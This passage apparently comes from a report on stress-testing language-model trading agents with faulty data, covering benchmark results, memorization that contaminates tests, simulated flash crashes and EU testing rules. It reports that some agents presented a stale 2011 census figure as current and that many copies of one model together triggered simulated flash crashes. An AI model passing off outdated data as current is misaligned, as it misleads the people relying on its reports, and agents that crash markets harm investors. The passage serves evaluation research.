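An agent might also never encounter the fault. If it requests a quote every five minutes, it has a one-in-five chance of seeing a fault that lasts one minute, and in the other runs it will appear robust. Kraishan excluded 226 of 1,920 runs because the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent never called the affected tool. A tester should report how often the fault reached the agent, along with the results for those runs.

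### TraderBench and agents that barely trade

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on historical crypto prices under four conditions. The first used the unaltered data. The noisy version added random price errors with a standard deviation of 2%. Another version added false breakouts, in which a price seems to leave its usual range, and the last added false signals aimed at common trading rules. The score, out of 100, combined returns, risk-adjusted returns, the share of winning trades and the largest fall in the account's value.

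| Model | Clean | Noisy | False breakouts | Targeted signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.2 | 32.2 | 33.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 33.1 | 32.3 | 33.2 | 34.1 |

According to the abstract, 8 of 13 models scored about 33 and varied by less than one point. Yuan and colleagues give 7 of 12 in the conference version. The two counts agree if the larger one treats Qwen3-32B with extended thinking as a separate model. In the full results, the scores of those eight models each varied by 0.8 to 1.8 points, so "less than one point" slightly understates the variation, though the scores barely moved.

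That isn't good evidence of robustness. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models hardly traded, or bought and held. An agent that ignores its feed will do much the same thing however badly the feed is corrupted. Gemma3-27B lost 28 points when the prices were noisy, but its score of 34.2 was slightly above those of the flat group. A ranking by stability would put Gemma3-27B last, even though it did at least as well as those models in every condition.

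A tester can compare the agent with one program that never trades and another that buys and holds. If the agent's scores and trades match either one, the test hasn't shown that the agent can handle bad data. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 are better candidates for robustness, because they seem to have traded actively and their scores varied by no more than 2.5 points. But the crypto test had only six tasks and each model ran once, so their stable scores could be partly luck.

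Extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers, added 26 points on finding financial facts and 0.3 on crypto trading. Both figures come from one model, Qwen3-32B, which was already in the flat group, so they don't show whether extended thinking would help a model that trades actively.

*TraderBench* also seems to treat the altered prices as the real market prices. An agent that doubted them would have had no separate true price to find, so the test can't measure whether an agent was right to halt.

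### Tests with failing tools and noisy prices

Research on general tool-using agents comes closer to testing a frozen feed. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded the tool responses an agent received during a task, then reran the task with one response changed. They could then add a proposed fix and repeat the same fault. They tested five agent set-ups on 120 scenarios each, ten for each kind of fault.

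On average, the agents handled 86% of timeouts correctly but only 50% of stale-data faults, where they had to point out that the data might be old. In one scenario, a tool answered a request for India's current population with the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents presented this figure as current, although the tool's response included the year.

In Mazumder and Lia's tests, automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but no fix they tried raised its success on stale data above 4 in 10. A retry can restore a lost connection, but a frozen feed will return the same old quote. Mazumder and Lia wrote the stale-data scenarios themselves and treat the findings as a hypothesis.

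Larger models don't necessarily cope better with faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) reports 1,350 tests with models of 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Faults, many of them permanent, cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its score. Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models without extended reasoning. The reasoning models changed their next action more often but were no more likely to recover.

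Two published studies gave trading agents altered market data, but neither focused on whether the agents would halt. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) added 5%, 10% and 20% noise to the price and volume data given to three leading models, and looked for warning signs of losses in the agents' plans and decisions. *TradeTrap* (Yan and colleagues) used false prices and measured returns and positions.

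Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, surveyed research on language-model traders and found that tests of operational risk mostly used deliberate attacks. Ordinary failures such as outages received much less attention. They also found no study that injected faults and then compared an agent's record of its holdings with a broker's. Searches for 2026 work found no test that gave a language-model trader bad ticks or frozen quotes and scored how it stopped and resumed trading.

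### When the model remembers the test

A test based on a famous event may measure a model's memory of that event. Wang and Saxena gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the 2013 hoax tweet, which said that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold in 28% of its decisions. In 98 of the 116 decisions where it did not sell, it named the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax.

After "Barack Obama" was replaced with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of its decisions. The claim and its source were otherwise the same, so the model, given the original wording, had probably recognized the old tweet rather than judged the report. A tester who used only that wording would have concluded that Gemini was fairly good at spotting hoaxes.

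Removing names from test data isn't always enough to stop a model from recognizing the events. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which models worked out hidden company names and dates from small clues, even when instructed not to use their memory. Price histories can also reveal the date, because models could recall exact index levels from before their training ended. A model that recognized the prices of 6 May 2010 might hold its shares because its training data included the recovery minutes later.

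The tester can change names, dates and price levels together, then compare the results with those from the original version. A large gap suggests contamination, but a small one doesn't rule it out, since the model may recognize both versions. Faults recorded after the model's training ended are safer, as are new ones that the tester invents and keeps private. Ren and colleagues cite a similar comparison for ordinary trading tests, in which agents' risk-adjusted returns fell by 51–62% after the end of the models' training data.

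### Limits of replay, simulation and single-agent tests

As in training, replayed prices can't react to the agent's orders. *Agent Trading Arena* (Ma, Du and colleagues) makes this point about historical backtests in general. This limitation matters little for an order of 300 shares in a large company. But if an order would have used up every bid, a replay can report a sale at a price the agent could never have got.

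A simulated market can react, but its results depend on its assumptions. Wang and Saxena changed theirs one at a time and counted the runs in which a false headline caused a flash crash:

| Change to the market | Crashes with 200 agents | Crashes with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Each order moves the price half as much | 13% | 100% |
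| The headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% |

The number of agents needed for a crash is therefore uncertain. The benefit of the fast path and hard limits is more reliable, since they kept the fall within 1.1 percentage points of the fall without agents in all 15 versions of the market.

A test of one agent can also miss what many copies do together. With the usual prompt, price changes alone didn't make GPT-5.6 Luna sell. Wang and Saxena then gave the simulated investors five different personalities, including a momentum trader, who follows recent price moves. A single-agent test would then have shown a few small sales, but with 400 Luna agents, the smaller sell program caused a flash crash in every run, up from none with the usual prompt.

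An operator can also connect the agent to the live feed and block its orders. This gives realistic data and plenty of calm hours in which to count false halts, but few serious faults. If one serious fault occurs every three months, collecting 300 would take 75 years.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an agent fails with probability p each time it meets a fault. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n:

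| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent with no failures in 300 trials could still fail about once in every 100 faults. If it meets 20 faults a year and each failure costs $5,000, the expected loss could be as high as $1,000 a year. Similarly, an agent with no false halts in 300 calm hours, or about 46 trading days, could still halt falsely about once every 100 calm hours.

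The trials have to be independent, and repeats of one scenario usually aren't. Suppose a tester runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the correlation between repeats is 0.5. By the formula for sources that share errors, ten repeats count as about 1.8 independent trials, so all 300 runs count as about 55. If none fails, the true failure rate could still be about 5%.

Kraishan's 58.8% detection rate for plausible wrong values came from 374 trials on only 24 tasks. After accounting for repeated trials on the same tasks, the 95% confidence interval ran from 45.7% to 71.2%, compared with about 54% to 64% if the trials had been independent. The 374 trials gave roughly as much information as 57 independent ones, so new scenarios would have added more information than further repeats.

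### Stress tests under EU rules

The EU's RTS 6, officially *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), requires investment firms to stress-test their trading algorithms. One test must use twice the highest number of messages the firm sent and received in the previous six months, and another must use twice its highest trading volume over that period.

Regulation (EU) 2017/589 makes these tests part of a yearly self-assessment. They must also cover the firm's controls, including its kill switch, without affecting live trading. The UK version, in the FCA Handbook, requires a firm to set out its testing method before it uses a new algorithm or substantially updates one.

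The message test could reveal a feed that falls behind or loses data during a burst, as Databento's did. Neither volume test requires a false price or a frozen quote, so a firm could pass both without finding out whether its language-model agent would sell on a false $20 tick. Trading venues have a broader duty under the FCA Handbook, which requires them to simulate system failures, outages and errors in matching trades.

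Deciding when to retest is also harder with a language model. Ren and colleagues point out that a vendor can update a hosted model, so the version a firm tested may not be the one trading. An operator should record the model version with each decision and rerun the full grid after a known change. Running a small set of private cases every week could catch some changes the vendor doesn't announce.
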